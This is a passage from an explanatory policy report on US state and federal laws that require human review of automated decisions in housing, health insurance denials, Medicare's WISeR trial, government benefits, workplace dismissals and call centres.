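Minnesota adds a right that would probably help Ruth more. She can question the result, learn why the profiling led to the decision and, if feasible, find out what she could have done to get a different one. She can also see the data about her and, if the company relied on inaccurate data, have them corrected and the decision re-evaluated. This would solve her problem if the software had confused her with a woman another landlord had evicted. But the statute doesn't require a person to do the re-evaluation, so the company could run the software again. And if the data are right but the scoring rule is foolish, Ruth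 only gets an explanation. Connecticut now has a similar right to challenge some results, which includes correction and re-evaluation for housing decisions.

Minnesota's law covers decisions about lending, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, jobs, health care and essential goods, according to Mondaq. Its exemptions remove much of this coverage. Privacy laws outside California generally don't protect people as employees or job applicants, and they exempt much of the data in credit reports. So Ruth couldn't use Minnesota's law against a hotel that rejected her as a cook. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $7,500 per violation, according to Perkins Coie. Until the end of January 2026, businesses were guaranteed 30 days to fix a violation.

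ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, calls the state privacy laws expensive for businesses and confusing for consumers, and wants Congress to replace them all with one national standard. A single standard would be simpler, but people in Minnesota could lose the right to question a result unless Congress included that right.

### A clinician has to make the refusal

Health insurance laws go further than an opt-out by specifying what kind of person must decide. California's SB 1120, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, was the first of these laws to address AI, according to Pluribus News' *New laws curb AI use in health insurance denials*. It bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that the care isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically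 necessary.

The law applies to reviews before, during and after treatment. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) lists further duties: the tools must use the patient's own clinical history, treat people fairly, be open to inspection by state agencies, and be reviewed periodically for accuracy. An insurer can still let software approve a request within seconds, because California's legislators, like the White House in 2022, required human involvement only in decisions that hurt people.

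Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed with laws in 2025, and Pluribus News also counts Connecticut. *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026) lists seven more. Bills in Louisiana and New Hampshire failed, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

State laws on insurers' use of AI vary widely in their wording. In Alabama, AI can't be the sole basis for a coverage decision, and insurers must disclose when they use it. They must also certify every year that they guard against discrimination and monitor accuracy, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*. Texas's wording is much stricter, barring insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision even "partly". Colorado's HB 1139, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers the firms that manage drug benefits and review claims on an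 insurer's behalf.

Some older state rules require a person to make certain decisions but don't mention AI. According to the *State AI Health Tracker*, a 2017 Arkansas law lets any "qualified person" approve a request but allows only a physician to refuse one, and an Alaska regulation also reserves refusals for health care providers. Such rules are probably harder to evade by arguing about what counts as AI.

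Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained in February 2024 that an insurer may use an algorithm to assist but can't rely on a prediction drawn from other patients in place of the patient's own history, doctor's advice and notes. A physician or other suitable professional must also review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. Despite this requirement, insurers evidently still issue many refusals that they reverse when challenged. They reversed about four in five of the refusals that people appealed in 2024.

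State laws also don't cover many patients. Large employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan, and federal law largely stops states from regulating such plans. In KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz says the state laws' likely effect is unclear. The American Medical Association supports the laws, but its chief executive also complains of delays and opaque decisions, which a doctor's signature wouldn't fix.

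### When is a refusal the clinician's own?

A doctor can sign the refusal of an insurance claim without having made the decision. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and procedures, and the doctors signed refusals for the mismatches in batches without opening the patients' files.

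Cigna replied that the program was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it reviewed mostly low-cost claims after patients had received the care. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead. Executives from Cigna and UnitedHealth have told a congressional committee that they don't use advanced AI to deny claims automatically, according to PYMNTS. Their statement can be true even if the doctor's part is a formality, because a doctor signed each refusal.

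A better test is what the reviewer considered. SB 1120 requires the clinician to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. A doctor who never opens the file can't do that, however long the review takes. Arizona's law requires the reviewer to use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Iowa's new law requires the reviewing organisation to explain a refusal in writing and attest to the reviewer's qualifications, but the attestation goes to the provider and not to the patient, as the National Law Review notes. Qualifications are easy to check, but they don't show what the reviewer considered, and every doctor in the Cigna case was presumably qualified.

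A UnitedHealth subsidiary used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, patients' families allege that managers pressed staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the prediction. If so, the staff involved had a file and some training but little freedom to disagree with the program. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care and doesn't decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let the breach of contract claims continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The families also say that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate, but that figure is only the share of appealed refusals that were reversed.

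A minimum review time would not guarantee a real review, because an insurer could leave each file open for, say, two minutes without reading it. Inspectors would learn more from the insurer's records, which could show whether the reviewer opened the medical notes, how often she disagreed with the software, and how disagreeing affected her bonus. California's inspection power might let regulators request these records. A reviewer who agrees with the software in 998 of 1,000 cases may be right every time, but it would be worth having another doctor recheck 50 of those cases.

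Outside insurance, California Governor Newsom signed a law in September 2026 that requires licensed health workers to remain the decision-makers in clinical settings, according to *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026). *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he vetoed two other AI bills meant to protect health workers.

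### Medicare's own experiment

While states were restricting automated refusals, the federal government began a trial of AI-assisted approval in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required advance approval. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model covers selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to care from 15 January 2026, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. A different technology company handles the requests in each state.

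*Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that CMS told Bloomberg Government that licensed clinicians would finalise any denial. CMS declined to explain how the algorithm used in Oklahoma works or to disclose the financial terms its vendor had negotiated. In general, CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for quality. The clinician who confirms a denial therefore works for a company that earns more when Medicare pays for less.

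Georgetown Center on Health Insurance Reforms' *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that about 62 percent of requests in Texas were approved at first, and that the rate rose to 84 percent after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that had failed at first, or about 58 percent. This is some of the better evidence that a required clinician can do more than sign off on decisions. But it is an early press figure from one state, and some requests may have succeeded because the clinic sent better paperwork, not because the physician spotted a mistake.

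After review, 16% of requests still failed, about twice the rate in Medicare Advantage. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS office responsible for the trial, told reporters to expect some difference at first, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. The process also burdens some patients whose requests succeed. RISE's *New report* says providers described elderly patients making extra visits just to strengthen the paperwork. BHM Healthcare Solutions' *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization* reports that hospitals have told Congress patients are waiting longer for care.

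A clinic can resubmit a rejected request with more evidence, but it can appeal formally only if it provides the service anyway and then submits a claim (DLA Piper, 2026). Suppose Ruth's father needs an injection for back pain and WISeR rejects the request. If his clinic won't risk treating him without payment, it will have no claim to appeal.

A bill introduced in December 2025, the Ban AI Denials in Medicare Act, would stop the trial. The Georgetown centre also reports that a determination by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has made repeal possible. Neither the bill nor a repeal appears to have passed Congress.

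### When the government decides

For her unemployment claim, Ruth needs a law that binds state agencies. New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, is the best-known attempt. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024 barred agencies from using automated systems to deliver benefits, or to make other decisions that materially affect people's rights or welfare, unless the law authorised the use and people kept the system under continuing, meaningful review. The reviewers had to understand the system's limits, be trained to use it and be able to change its decisions.

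That definition is one of the better ones in American law, but it may not have lasted long. In February 2025 New York amended the act, apparently replacing most of the review requirement with a public inventory of the state's AI, a duty to disclose software used in employment decisions, and protections for state employees. Even the original act concerned how agencies supervised their systems. It gave claimants no new right to ask for their own cases to be reconsidered, so they would have depended on the hearings that benefits law already provides.

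Montana's HB 178, in force since October 2025, is less famous and probably more useful to someone like Ruth. It requires a human in an appropriate, responsible position to review any decision or recommendation by a government body's AI system that could affect a person's rights or privileges. Ruth wouldn't have to request the review. However, this is routine checking, and a reviewer who sees only the wage records the software used would be in much the same position as Michigan's investigators. Michigan's law, passed after the MiDAS affair, is narrower but addresses the cause more directly.

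Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that several states had passed laws in the first half of 2026 on their own use of AI, though some of these laws aimed to encourage it. Merchant reports that a 2026 California law requires public school employees and contractors to be human.

### Dismissed by software

California's legislature first tried to regulate automated dismissals in 2025 with SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses" Act. The bill would have required employers to involve a person in decisions to discipline or dismiss a worker, rather than rely solely on software. Employers would also have had to give workers written notice at least 30 days before using such software for most employment decisions (Karasik, Johnsrud and Schaller, *Robo Boss Rejection*, 2025).

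Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that covered "even the most innocuous tools". He also disliked a restriction on using customer ratings as the main input, because he considered the ratings a useful way to reward good employees. According to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025), he added that the state privacy agency's forthcoming rules already "partially covered" the subject. That was true, but those rules let many employers avoid offering an opt-out or an appeal.

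The bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, returned with a narrower version, SB 947, which met most of Newsom's objections. It does not require advance notice or notice to job applicants, and it does not ban customer ratings. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Johnson reports that he approved seven of nine union-backed AI bills that year, including SB 947, while preparing for an expected run for president.

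Suppose Ruth works in a hotel kitchen where software times every dish and scores the cooks, and the software recommends dismissing her. Under the bill's final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the hotel may not rely solely on the software. If it relies "primarily" on the score, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the score inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the hotel may not use the score to discipline or dismiss her.

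The June draft required an "independent investigation". The final version weakens this by letting the reviewer corroborate the score with either the data that went into it or other evidence, such as personnel files, colleagues' reviews or interviews. If another cook has been logging in under Ruth's name, her score will be wrong but will still match the timing records. A manager could quickly find the mistake by asking the head chef, but the law doesn't require the manager to check anything beyond the records.

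Sometimes the original data are enough for a reviewer to catch a mistake. The Assembly committee described AI cameras in delivery vans that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. A manager who watched the video would presumably see the other car, but a log of sudden braking would not show it.

Ruth would learn about the software when the hotel dismissed her. The notice must tell her that the hotel relied primarily on the software, that a human corroborated the result, and whom she can contact. She can then ask for a description of her data. Earlier drafts would have given her a copy of twelve months of it. The law requires the human check before she is dismissed, but it doesn't let her appeal. The contact person has to provide information but doesn't have to reconsider the decision.

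The law is stronger on proof. Once someone shows in an enforcement case that the hotel used such software to discipline Ruth, the hotel has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. Otherwise employers could avoid the law by describing every score as one factor among several. But Ruth can't bring that case herself. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and the successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is very little for a large hotel, although a court can also award damages.

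Legislators also dropped the June draft's explicit protection for independent contractors. The final duties refer to employees, so a driver locked out of an app may first have to show that she is an employee. Uber and Lyft opposed the June version. A union can waive the law in a collective agreement that offers other protection from management by algorithm.

Unions argued for the bill partly by citing a 2025 survey in which 60 percent of managers said they used AI for important decisions about workers. A fifth of those managers, which would be 12 percent of all managers surveyed, let it decide without human input. ResumeBuilder, which ran the survey, sells help with job applications, so the figure is only a rough guide. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that the bill covered low-risk tools as well as harmful ones and would expose small employers to costly lawsuits.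 The final version weakens much of that objection, since the corroboration duty applies only to discipline and dismissal and workers can't sue.

The No Robot Bosses Act, which senators introduced in July 2023, would also have required human oversight of automated employment decisions, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

### Getting a person on the phone

The least demanding version of the right is to have a human answer. Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act on 29 July 2025, according to GovInfo's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would require businesses to disclose whether a customer was dealing with AI and whether the agent was outside the United States. Businesses would also have to transfer customers immediately to a human in the United States if they asked, according to Congress.wiki's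 *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to the copy of its record in WTFVote's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*.

The bill also aims to protect call-centre jobs, which about three million Americans hold. Companies would have to give 120 days' notice before moving this work abroad, and those that moved it could lose access to federal grants and loans. *US Senators Propose Bill to Mandate the Right to Human Customer Service* (Mitchell, 2025) cites an official projection of 150,000 fewer call-centre jobs by 2033 and notes that AI may remove many more.

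Gallego argues for the transfer right by saying that people who ring customer service are usually already having a bad day and should be able to talk to "a real human being". Roughly 70 percent of Americans find automated phone systems frustrating compared with human agents, according to CBS News. A better argument is that automation handles unusual problems badly. A caller can't always describe such a problem in terms a menu or chatbot recognises, and if she can't reach a person, she may never get to make a formal complaint.

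The main argument against the requirement is cost, particularly because the transfer to a person must be "immediate". Suppose 100 customers ask for a person at the same moment and each call lasts ten minutes. The company would need 100 free agents to transfer them all at once, but only about 17 if it could call everyone back within an hour. Financial Services Perspectives, a law blog, warned that banks and lenders with offshore call centres would have to change their operations significantly. Klarna's reversal also suggests that some companies may keep people available without a law.

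Combining the two aims makes the bill harder to defend as a consumer measure. A caller whose account was wrongly frozen needs someone who can unfreeze it, and an agent in Manila with that power helps her more than one in Phoenix without it. The summary mentions the agent's location but no power to solve the problem. A simpler law might require a callback within a fixed time from someone authorised to act, wherever that person works.

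In August 2024 the Biden administration announced plans for a rule that would let customers of banks and other financial firms reach a person by pressing a single button. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau never finished the rule. Several states, including Utah and Maine, have passed laws about telling people when they are talking to a chatbot, but these laws don't require companies to provide a person instead.
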